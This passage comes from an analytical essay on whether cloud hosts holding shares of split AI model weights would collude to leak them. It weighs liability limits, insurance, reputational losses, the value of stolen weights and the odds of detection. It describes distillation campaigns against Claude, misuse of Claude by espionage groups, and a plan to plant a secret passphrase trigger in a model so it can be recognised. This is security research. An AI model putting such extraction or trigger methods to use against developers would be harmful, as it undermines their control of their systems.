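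The effect of such a limit depends on how much the developer spends. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google averages $16.5 billion a year. If the standard limit applied to that contract, Google could owe up to about $16.5 billion, almost three times the gain from the $6 billion model. Very large customers negotiate their own terms, so the actual limit may be higher or lower. A smaller developer that spends $50 million a year with each of two hosts could recover at most $100 million from them, so p* would be 6,000%.

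A limit may not apply to deliberate theft, however. Google Cloud's standard terms don't limit liability for infringing the other party's intellectual property, which they define to include trade secrets. California law governs those terms, and under it a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for deliberately injuring someone. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also invalidates clauses that only limit damages. But the rule doesn't cover a plain breach of contract, so the developer would have to show that the host also violated a legal duty that exists outside the contract. The duty not to steal trade secrets is an obvious candidate.

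A vaguely worded exception may not lift the limit on damages. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), New York's highest court considered a contract that made an exception for "willful acts". A software company had deliberately abandoned the contract because fulfilling it would have been unprofitable. The court ruled that the limit still applied because the exception required an intention to harm the customer, and the company had acted only in its own financial interest. A colluding host could similarly argue that it wanted to profit from the model, not hurt the developer.

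I expect that argument to fail if the host stole the developer's property, because theft is a much more serious wrong than abandoning a job. Still, the developer can avoid the dispute by stating in the contract that no liability limit applies if a host discloses its share of the weights or combines it with another host's.

The developer might also want the host to promise a fixed payment for collusion, much like the deposits in the cryptographers' schemes. American courts generally enforce such a clause only if the amount was a reasonable estimate of the developer's loss, and they can refuse to enforce one meant purely as a deterrent. A developer whose model earns billions of dollars a year could justify a very large sum, but it couldn't simply choose whatever figure brings p* below the detection probability it expects.

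### Why insurance would probably not pay

Insurance lowers a company's loss from an ordinary breach. If an insurer covered, say, $50 million of an $80 million settlement, the company would lose only $30 million, plus any increase in its premiums. A host that colluded would probably have to pay the full $80 million itself.

Insurers don't generally cover harm that the policyholder caused on purpose. Under California's Insurance Code, an insurer "is not liable for a loss caused by the wilful act of the insured". Cyber policies usually exclude deliberate crimes and dishonesty too, although they may cover an employee's crime if senior managers knew nothing about it. That exception wouldn't apply to an agreement between two hosts to combine their weight shares, because senior managers would need to approve it.

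However, many policies apply the exclusion only after a final court ruling that the policyholder acted deliberately. Until then, the insurer may have to pay the host's lawyers. A host that settles without admitting anything, as Comcast and Conduent did, could avoid such a ruling and ask its insurer to contribute to the settlement. The insurer would have good reason to refuse if the evidence of collusion was strong. Even if it paid, the policy's limit would probably be small compared with a claim for billions of dollars.

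## How markets punish deliberate misconduct compared with being hacked

Insurers treat a company that caused harm on purpose differently from one that was attacked, and investors probably do too. The main objection to estimating L from data breaches is therefore that the usual 1% to 2% fall in share price may understate the losses of a host that deliberately leaked its customer's model weights.

The difference could also be smaller than it seems. A hack exposes weak defences, which worry every customer with data on the company's servers, but a host caught colluding can dismiss the executives responsible. Economists have measured how share prices react to other kinds of misconduct, which gives some idea of the size of the difference.

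### How researchers isolate reputational loss

Reputational loss is what remains of a company's fall in value after subtracting costs such as fines and settlements. When a company has falsified its accounts, part of the fall has nothing to do with reputation either, because investors learn that the company was never worth what they paid for it. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, therefore subtract that correction as well:

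reputational loss = total abnormal fall − fines − settlements − correction of false accounts

The remainder is mostly profit that investors expect the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders will leave or demand better terms. It also includes the cost of new controls and of managers' time.

To adapt an example from the paper, suppose a company without debt has assets of $100 million and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets, or $150 million. Its managers overstate the assets by $10 million, which raises its market value to $165 million. When the truth comes out, the value should fall by $15 million even if nobody punishes the company. Suppose it falls by $61 million instead, and the company pays $5 million in fines and settlements. The reputational loss is then $41 million (61 − 15 − 5).

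L would be $46 million. It would exclude the other $15 million, because the company never really had that value. The share price of a host with honest accounts would need no correction, unless profits from the stolen model had already raised it.

Reputational loss is what remains after the other terms are subtracted, so it includes any errors in them. If investors expected $20 million in fines and the company paid $5 million, the formula would count the extra $15 million as lost reputation. Karpoff and colleagues assume that investors predict the penalties correctly on average.

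### Accounting fraud

Karpoff and colleagues studied all 585 cases of false accounting that the SEC and the US Justice Department brought between 1978 and 2002. Share prices fell by an average of 25% on the day news first emerged that something was wrong. For the 384 companies with enough data, the falls on all days with related news, such as charges and lawsuits, added up to 38%.

These 384 companies lost $152.5 billion in total. Correcting the false accounts explains 24.5% of that, and fines and settlements another 8.8%. The remaining two-thirds is the estimated reputational loss, which is more than 7.5 times the fines and settlements.

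Without the correction of false accounts, the 38% fall would be about 29%, which is 22 times the 1.3% average fall after a data breach. The 29% is approximate because large companies dominate the dollar totals but not the average percentage. If the same 22-fold difference held for hosts, breach data would be almost useless for estimating L.

The ratio would probably be smaller for hosts. Investors were themselves the victims of these frauds, and a company has trouble borrowing when nobody believes its accounts. A host that leaked weights could still have reliable accounts. The sample also favours large falls in share price, because regulators often opened a case after a conspicuous announcement and were probably less likely to notice a fraud that barely moved the price.

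The result also holds without the companies that failed. About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, but the shares of the rest still fell by 34%, and reputation accounted for an even larger part of their losses.

One finding suggests that hosts could be vulnerable to reputational losses. Reputation made up a larger part of the loss at companies that spent money on research or had large intangible assets, although both results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Karpoff and colleagues expected this because such companies depend more on promises that are hard to write into a contract and enforce. A host's promise not to collude is also hard to enforce, because the developer can't watch everything the host does with its share of the weights.

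### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied a setting in which reputational loss is easier to measure. British financial regulators at the time normally announced a case only after finishing it and setting the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day. Private lawsuits rarely followed.

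The researchers found 83 cases against listed companies or their subsidiaries between 2001 and 2011. They kept the 40 in which the news had not leaked, the penalty was clear and no other news interfered. The companies were worth £23.6 billion on average, so some were as large as a substantial cloud provider.

| Who the misconduct harmed | Cases | Change in share price over three days | Fines and compensation | Reputational effect |
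|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.6% | 0.3% | −2.3% |
| Outsiders | 14 | +0.2% | 0.2% | +0.4% |
| All | 40 | −1.7% | 0.3% | −1.4% |

The cases involving customers included the sale of unsuitable mortgage products, and those involving outsiders included poor checks against money laundering. Share prices rose slightly for the companies that harmed outsiders, but the rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Differences in fines can't explain the gap between the two groups, because the average fine was larger for harming outsiders.

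Armour and colleagues describe the reputational loss as nearly nine times the fines, a ratio that leaves out the compensation companies paid to customers. The loss was about five times the fines and compensation combined.

Pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares lost about as much value as the legal penalties cost. The asset manager Mirova gives the figures in a summary of the paper under the same title. Across 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, share prices fell by an average of 1.7% when the first allegations appeared. In the cases with penalty data, fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.3% of the company's value, but its shares fell by only 0.6%. Leaving out cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about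 a fifth of the fall, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational loss. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the replication is not fully independent.

The likely explanation is that customers change their behaviour when they expect the company to cheat them too. A bank customer who reads about mis-sold mortgages has reason to distrust the bank's next offer, but a paint company's pollution doesn't change the paint its customers get.

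Other research suggests that the published loss estimates may be too high. Armour and colleagues note that Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of lawsuits, perhaps because the sample included milder cases. De Batz and Kočenda (2024) combined more than 100 studies of financial crime and found signs that researchers publish large falls in share prices more readily than small ones. After correcting for this, they still found a significant fall.

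### Whether motive and size matter

The British data also provide a rough test of whether investors care about motive. Among the 26 cases that harmed customers or investors, Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with other failings, such as poor protection of customers' confidential data. Reputational losses differed by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

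That is evidence against the idea that investors punish a greedy company much more than a careless one. But 26 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and some of the mis-selling may also have been careless. None of the cases resembles a secret agreement to steal a customer's most valuable property.

Larger companies lost a smaller percentage of their value in the same 26 cases. Taken literally, the estimate means that a company 100 times larger would lose 2.3 percentage points less, enough to cancel the average reputational loss. A $3 trillion cloud company is very roughly 100 times as large as the average company in the sample. Extrapolating that far is unsafe because the largest company in the sample was worth only £108 billion, and the effect of size disappears in some versions of the test. Still, the estimate is consistent with Benaroch's finding that large providers' shares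 showed no discernible drop after client breaches.

### What a weight leak would harm

A weight leak harms the developer, which is the host's customer, so the British results on harm to customers are the closest match. But those British companies mostly sold to the general public, so anyone could imagine being the next victim, whereas most of a large cloud company's customers have no model to steal.

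A leak could also harm the public. If the weights reached criminals who used the model to attack computer networks, most of the victims would do no business with the host. The British and environmental studies suggest that investors would hardly punish the host for this harm, apart from the fines they expected it to pay. The host's loss could therefore be tiny compared with the damage from the leak.

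A VoxEU column on the British study concludes that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties. The same reasoning applies to hosts. A government worried about what criminals could do with a leaked model can't rely on the host's customers to punish the leak.

### Companies that sold trust

Most of the companies in these studies sold something other than trust. The losses can be far larger when trust is the product.

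Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees. It audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in late 2001 after hiding its debts. In January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm in March, and hundreds of clients left before a jury convicted it in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

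Andersen was a culprit and lost nearly everything, but not all of the loss was reputational. A convicted firm could not go on auditing listed companies, so clients had a practical reason to leave as soon as a conviction looked possible. A year earlier, Andersen had paid a $7 million fine over its audits of Waste Management and kept most of its clients.

DigiNotar, by contrast, was hacked. It was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites so that browsers can detect impostors. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to create hundreds of false certificates, and somebody used one to spy on Gmail users in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. It became public at the end of August, after a user in Iran noticed a false certificate. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the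 company was bankrupt by 20 September.

DigiNotar made things worse by concealing the attack, but it would have been in serious trouble anyway, because nobody could be sure which of its certificates were genuine. A hack can therefore ruin a company that sells only trust, even if the company has betrayed no one.

Symantec, a much larger security company, also ran a certificate business. It was itself at fault, though apparently through carelessness. In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec staff had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. In March 2017 Google accused Symantec of failing to supervise the checks behind at least 30,000 certificates and announced that the Chrome browser would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec called the accusation exaggerated.

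Symantec sold the business that year to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million in cash and a roughly 30% stake in DigiCert. Symantec lost its position in the market, but the customers were still worth a lot to a buyer. Symantec as a whole was worth about $18 billion, so even getting nothing for the business would not have ruined it.

The closest case to deliberate collusion is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The American and West German intelligence services secretly bought it in 1970 and had many of the machines rigged so that they could read customers' messages. When press reports alleged this in the 1990s, several governments suspended their contracts, but the company stayed in business.

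The Washington Post and two European broadcasters published proof in February 2020, 50 years after the secret purchase. By then the owners had sold the company's assets, so much of the commercial damage fell on a successor firm, which cut most of its staff after Switzerland held up its exports. The intelligence services wanted information more than profit, so their tolerance for lost sales is weak evidence of how an ordinary host would behave. But the case shows that customers may stay despite serious suspicions, and that L can be close to zero if proof is published after the owners have sold.

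Courts and regulators could shut Andersen out of its market, and browser makers could do the same to DigiNotar. No outside body has that power over a cloud company. If a large one leaked weights, each customer would decide separately whether to leave, so Symantec is a better guide to its loss than DigiNotar. A small host that sells only secure storage for weight shares would be more like DigiNotar.

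### How much larger the loss from collusion might be

A developer can estimate the loss from deliberate collusion by multiplying the loss from a breach by a misconduct multiple, the ratio of collusion losses to breach losses. The table compares the results of the misconduct studies with the average fall of 1.3% after a data breach.

| Type of misconduct | Average fall in share price | Multiple of the breach fall |
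|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders, UK | None | 0 |
| Environmental violations, at the first allegation | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| Harm to customers or investors, UK | 2.6% | 2 |
| Accounting fraud, without the correction of accounts | 29% | 22 |

The British figure for customers and investors is the most relevant. It is 1.4 times the fall after a breach if that fall is 1.9%, as Tosun found, and 3.3 times if the fall is 0.8%, the average for all kinds of cyber incident.

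Deliberate harm to customers has sometimes cost a very large company more than that. In September 2016, American authorities fined Wells Fargo $185 million because employees had opened around two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bank was worth about $250 billion, and its shares had fallen about 11% by the end of the month. Other banks' shares also fell, so the scandal explains only part of the drop. If it explains 6 or 7 percentage points, the multiple is about 5. However, the case is famous partly because the losses were so large, so it belongs at the upper end of the range.

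A defensible range for the multiple is 1 to 5, and the best single guess is 2. At 1, investors would treat collusion no more harshly than a breach, and the British comparison of motives can't rule that out. The accounting-fraud figure of 22 is too high for a host whose accounts remain reliable.

The evidence for this range is weak. The best guess depends on 26 British cases, most of them at financial companies. Those cases vary so much that the true average fall could plausibly be from 0.3% to 5%. The breach figure is also uncertain, and it comes from another country and a later decade. The upper limit depends on one bank and a guess about how much of its fall the scandal caused.

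Applying the multiple also doesn't remove the need to know the breach loss. In the earlier example of two very large cloud companies that would each lose $3 billion over the $6 billion model, p* was 100%. A multiple of 2 lowers it to 50%, and a multiple of 5 lowers it to 20%. But if they would lose almost nothing from a breach, the loss would still be tiny after multiplying it by 5.

The fines in the British cases were small, so a developer should separately add the much larger penalties for stealing trade secrets. For a small host that sells only secure storage, the developer doesn't need a multiple and can assume the host would lose its entire value if customers learned of the collusion while its owners still held their shares.

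## What leaked model weights are worth to the hosts

Most of the examples so far have assumed that the model is worth $6 billion to the hosts that steal it. That figure is invented, and p* depends on it as much as on the hosts' losses. If two hosts would each lose $3 billion, p* is 100% when the model's value to them, V, is $6 billion, but only 10% when V is $600 million.

V counts only what the colluding hosts would receive from the leaked weights. This can differ greatly from both what the developer has already spent on making the model and the profit it would lose from a leak. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes weights as "the crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work, because they embody large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. Those investments give the developer a good reason to guard the weights, but they don't measure what a thief would gain.

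In January 2024, someone at a company with early access to a model from the French developer Mistral posted the weights online, apparently earning nothing from it. A leak like that can cost a developer billions in sales, but the savings go to its customers. By contrast, hosts that study a stolen model in private may gain a lot before the developer loses any customers.

### What it would cost to build the model again

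A host that could build an equally good model itself would risk no more for leaked weights than the cost of building that model, plus whatever extra it would pay to have it sooner. Developers rarely publish what their models cost to build, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates how many arithmetic operations it took to train a model.

If we assume that an Nvidia H100-class chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training and rents for $2 an hour, one dollar buys about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

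| Model | Release | Training operations | Cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $690 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million |

The conversion gives $4.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 model, close to the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for the training run. The operation counts are less certain. Epoch AI labels its counts for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative" and gives none for newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A model trained with ten times as many operations as Grok 4 would cost about $7 billion to train at the same prices.

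The table also covers only the successful run. Failed runs, experiments, data and salaries could multiply the cost several times.

But the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of model capability, and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If the estimates are right, Moonshot, Kimi's Chinese developer, nearly matched GPT-5 within six months using less than a tenth of the computing. Some of that saving may come from training on other companies' models, which Moonshot's American competitors accuse it of doing.

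Measured by replacement cost, leaked weights are therefore worth anywhere from tens of millions of dollars, for a model that others are about to match, to several billion for the newest models. Replacement cost is also a poor measure of what the weights are worth to a host that has no AI researchers and would never have built a model.

### What the hosts could earn before others catch up

Another way to estimate V is to ask how much the hosts could earn from the model while it is still better than what everyone can get for free:

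V = extra yearly profit × years until equally good models are freely available

If the extra profit is $3 billion a year and lasts four months, V is $1 billion. The extra profit disappears once an equally good model is free, because any competitor can then offer it.

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI's study of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. "Clearly better" means ahead in more than 95% of estimates made from random resamples of the benchmark scores. The average gap was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. If the open-weight model must outscore the leading model, the gap is six months and V rises to $1.5 billion.

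Even six months may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. According to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that some companies may run the open models badly, which would exaggerate the difference. Doubling a four-month gap gives eight months and a V of $2 billion. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, puts the gap at three to seven months since early 2025 but calls such measures incomplete, because they test coding in a much simpler setup than the tools the models train with.

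The gap starts at the model's release, so V also depends on when the hosts rebuild the weights. The table assumes a constant extra profit of $3 billion a year.

| When the hosts rebuild the weights | Four-month gap | Six-month gap | Eight-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | $1.75 billion | $2.25 billion | $2.75 billion |
| On release | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion |
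| Two months after release | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Six months after release | Nothing | Nothing | $0.5 billion |

Assuming a constant profit overstates what the hosts would earn, because the stolen model loses its edge as free models improve. If the extra profit instead fell steadily from $3 billion a year at release to zero at the end of the gap, the figures for a model rebuilt on release would halve, and those for later dates would fall by more. With a four-month gap, for example, a model rebuilt two months after release would earn about $0.13 billion instead of $0.5 billion. The developer may also release a better model before the free models catch up, which would reduce the stolen model's edge sooner.

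### Why $3 billion a year would be hard to earn

$3 billion is modest compared with the whole market. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion in August 2026, so the hosts would need profits equal to less than 5% of that. But they would have to earn the money without anyone recognising the model.

Storing and starting the model would be easy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a few servers with eight large chips each. Serving it to millions of users takes far more hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in mid-2026 that demand for model output was growing much faster than the supply of computing power.

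A host with spare chips could rent them out anyway, so V includes only what the stolen model earns on top of the rent. Suppose this extra profit is 30% of the rent (an invented figure). To make an extra $3 billion a year, the hosts would then need chips that rent for $10 billion a year, which is nearly as much capacity as Anthropic has agreed to rent from Amazon and far more than a small host has.

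Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that thieves would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model. His example is Russia, which has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the thieves took a model that was not yet on sale, he expects the developer to release it and undercut them. The largest cloud companies have as many chips as anyone, so the shortage doesn't apply to them.

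The hosts can't sell a stolen model openly, because the developer could recognise it, and a cloud company that had never trained a leading model would have to explain where this one came from. A host with its own AI laboratory could more easily claim as its own work either the stolen model or one trained on the stolen model's answers.

Hosts could avoid the problem by using the model only internally. Suppose two hosts would each have paid the developer $300 million a year for their staff to use the model, and running it themselves costs half as much. Over four months, each would save $50 million, for a joint gain of $100 million, a tenth of the earlier estimate.

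### What a buyer would pay

Hosts that can't use the model themselves could sell the weights, but no public market exists to show the price. In a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee guesses that another country might pay $100 million or more, but no known sale supports the figure.

He doubts the weights are worth even that amount. Open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, and the buyer couldn't profit from selling access. The buyer would also learn little about AI research from the weights, because they reveal the model's architecture but not much about how the developer trained it. He assumes that only countries competing to build advanced AI would be interested, which leaves very few possible buyers.

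A buyer pays no more for the weights than an equally good substitute costs. When the cheapest substitute is worse than the stolen model, the buyer may also pay for the difference:

highest price = cost of the substitute + value of the stolen model − value of the substitute

Suppose a buyer values the stolen model at $1 billion but could spend $50 million to make an imitation it values at $800 million. The buyer should then pay at most 50 + 1,000 − 800 = $250 million for the weights. If better methods raise the imitation's value to $950 million, the highest price falls to $100 million.

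This is why a model can be worth $1 billion to its user and still sell for a tenth of that. Selling to several buyers would raise total revenue, but each buyer would pay less if it expected its rivals to have the same model.

### Imitation through a model's outputs

The cheapest substitute for a leading model may be a model trained on its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported this kind of extraction, which is usually called distillation.

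In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic, distillation lets a competitor acquire a model's abilities in a fraction of the time and "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them.

Anthropic has since made larger accusations. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a letter to two senators about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* covers a later report in which Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot.

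In *So you want to steal a model?*, the blogger zeetwii suggests estimating the cost of such campaigns from Anthropic's prices per token. If an average exchange has 5,000 tokens in each direction, it costs 15 cents at $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received. The table applies that assumed price to each campaign.

| Company accused | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Cost at 15 cents each |
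|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | $22,500 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 million | $0.5 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | $2 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million | $4.3 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | 23 million | $3.5 million |

Long coding sessions cost more than 15 cents, but even at $1 per exchange the largest campaign would have cost about $29 million. The imitator also has to pay for its own training and researchers. Still, these sums are well below $100 million.

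In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on the distillation of American AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their AI development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 and K3 models on the outputs of 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They also consider distillation faster and cheaper than ordinary development, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*.

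The accusers have their own interests, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the US government wants to keep its lead over China. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told the Global Times that the accusations were meant to hold back China's technology and that distillation is common across the industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, so he isn't neutral either. For estimating V, the only point that matters here is that imitation works, and neither side denies it.

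How well imitation works is less clear. Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. But Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Imitations also go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

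The price of imitation and the four-month gap are linked reasons for a low V. If open-weight developers keep up partly by distilling, as Anthropic claims, then blocking distillation would raise V by making the substitute more expensive and the gap longer. Anthropic says it is building tools to detect and frustrate distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the U.S. government's plan against distillation will frighten Chinese laboratories.

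The labs' alleged behaviour is probably the best evidence for a low V. They badly wanted Claude's abilities and seem to have got much of what they wanted for a few million dollars. A host could do the same through intermediaries, without another host's help. But the labs' spending doesn't show what they would have paid for the weights, because as far as anyone knows nobody offered them for sale. The weights would have given the labs the complete model, and Anthropic couldn't have cut off their access.

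### When the weights could be worth billions

The limits on V are much weaker for an unreleased model. It may be a long time before any open-weight model matches it, and outsiders can't train on its answers. Epoch AI points out that leading companies hold back some of their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so its four-month estimate of the gap doesn't include them.

A restricted model can also attract strong demand. According to Kundu, Anthropic claimed in a letter that Alibaba was trying to reproduce the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers far better than its predecessors at coding and cybersecurity. Two days after the letter, the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos and a related model, Fable, and Anthropic temporarily switched off public access to both.

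#### Use in AI research

Banerjee sees the most value in a stolen model that speeds up AI research. He imagines an unreleased model that makes its owner's research five times faster and would do the same for a thief. A much smaller speedup would still make V large. If two hosts together spend $15 billion a year on AI research and the model makes that research 20% more productive, the benefit over four months is $1 billion. If they spend $50 billion a year and keep the same advantage for a year, the benefit is $10 billion.

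These sums assume that results improve in proportion to researchers' productivity. Often they won't, because experiments also need chips, which a stolen model doesn't supply. The hosts could also pay for access to a released model, so stealing it helps them only where the developer refuses to sell access or forbids the use they have in mind. Developers' terms commonly forbid using a model's answers to train a competitor, which is the use a host with its own AI laboratory would value most.

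Such a host could also study the weights for clues about how the developer built the model. Banerjee expects this to yield few insights, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the developer's algorithmic innovations. They also report that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Learning eight months' worth of improvements would save a host about $350 million on a $700 million training run. Weights reveal only part of what the developer knows, so the real saving would be smaller, though it could recur in later models.

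All of these uses are private, so the host doesn't need customers for the stolen model and nobody outside sees it. They are therefore the most convincing case for a V of several billion dollars, even though the productivity gain is a guess.

#### Military and cyber use

A government could buy weights without expecting to profit from them. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* documents military interest in imitating American models, and the actual weights would be better than an imitation. Having the weights would also let a military run the model on its own computers, where the developer couldn't see the military's questions or shut off its access.

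Open-weight models, the free substitutes for leaked weights, take longer to catch up in cyber capabilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months, compared with four months for capabilities in general. A few extra months with a better hacking tool could be worth a lot to an intelligence service.

But governments have cheaper options than leaked weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to rewrite its malicious software automatically whenever security products detected it. The group used ordinary Claude models and didn't need the weights. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in that report involved Anthropic's most powerful models. However, Anthropic cut off the groups it found, which gives a spy agency a reason to prefer a private copy.

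A government with skilled hackers could also try to steal the weight shares from the hosts. It has no reason to pay the hosts more than the theft would cost, including the risk of failure. Splitting the weights makes theft more expensive because the hackers have to break into several companies, so it may raise the price colluding hosts can charge.

Most criminals would pay little for leaked weights because they can download other models for free, including versions with their safety limits removed. CBS News reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for such versions, though these are worse than the best closed models. Only a government that can't easily steal the weights itself and thinks a six-month lead is worth billions would pay a high price. No such offer is publicly known, and the hosts' home government would probably punish a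 sale to a foreign military more harshly than any other use of the weights.

### Low, middle and high values

No single figure for V fits every model. The table gives three values to set against the hosts' losses.

| V | How the hosts gain | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | They use the model internally or sell one copy | The model is already on sale, free models will match it within months, and distillation gives buyers most of its abilities |
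| $1 billion | They earn $3 billion a year for four months, or use the model in their own AI research | They have about $10 billion a year of chips and can disguise the model, or they already spend about $15 billion a year on research that it makes 20% more productive |
| $10 billion | They use the model in very large research programmes, or sell it to a government | The model is unreleased and far ahead for about a year, and the hosts spend about $50 billion a year on research or the government has no cheaper way to get it |

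For a model already on sale, V is probably between $0.1 billion and $1 billion. V would reach $1 billion only with a great deal of hidden business or a large research programme, so a developer that plans with that figure is being cautious. The $6 billion in the earlier examples would be plausible only for an unreleased model or an unusually motivated buyer.

These values depend on how new the model is as well as on who the hosts are. A backup of a year-old model is worth almost nothing to them, while next year's model could be worth billions. A developer that splits its weights among hosts can therefore keep V low by giving them only released models, but it then has to protect its most valuable weights some other way.

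## The chance of being detected and blamed

Even a small V can make collusion worthwhile if the hosts are unlikely to be detected and blamed. The share-price studies don't help estimate that chance, because every breach in them became public. They show only what a company loses after investors learn of a breach, so a developer still has to multiply that loss by the chance that the breach becomes public.

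Collusion is probably harder to discover than an intrusion. A hacked company wants to find the intruder and can search its own records. When hosts collude, the companies that hold the records want to hide the leak, and the victim can't inspect their systems.

### What has to happen before a host pays

A colluding host loses money only if someone notices a possible leak, establishes that the leaked model is the developer's, and shows which hosts were responsible. The detection probability, p, is the product of the three chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With invented chances of 50%, 80% and 40%,

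p = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16.

With a 16% chance of being detected and blamed, collusion is unprofitable only if the hosts' combined losses exceed 6.25V. Even the maximum fine for stealing a trade secret, 3V, would not be enough.

A developer gains most by improving the weakest step. Raising the chance of blaming the right hosts from 40% to 80% would double p to 32%, while raising the chance of identifying the model from 80% to 100% would only increase p to 20%.

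### How long breaches stay hidden

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes a study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. On average they took 183 days to identify the breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a much shorter time, a median of 14 days, for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. A few very long cases raise an average much more than a median, and criminals who demand a ransom reveal themselves quickly.

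Intruders who want to stay hidden go undetected for longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities. Some spies who used the hacking tool BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered the spies, they could no longer tell how the spies had got in.

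These figures cover only breaches that somebody found, so they measure how long discovery takes but not how often it happens. They also depend on victims looking for evidence. In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the victim itself found the first sign of the intrusion. A developer whose hosts collude would rarely find such a sign, because the copying would happen on the hosts' machines.

The developer would therefore depend on outside clues, such as a suspiciously similar product or a report from an insider. The chance of an insider's report rises with the number of people who know about the leak. If each person has a 0.5% chance per year of talking (an invented figure), a secret that five people know has a 12% chance of coming out within five years. With 50 people, the chance is 71%.

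### Recognising the model

If a host sells access to a stolen model, the developer can buy access and test it. Banerjee thinks a developer could easily recognise its model this way, for example by training it in advance to react to a secret passphrase.

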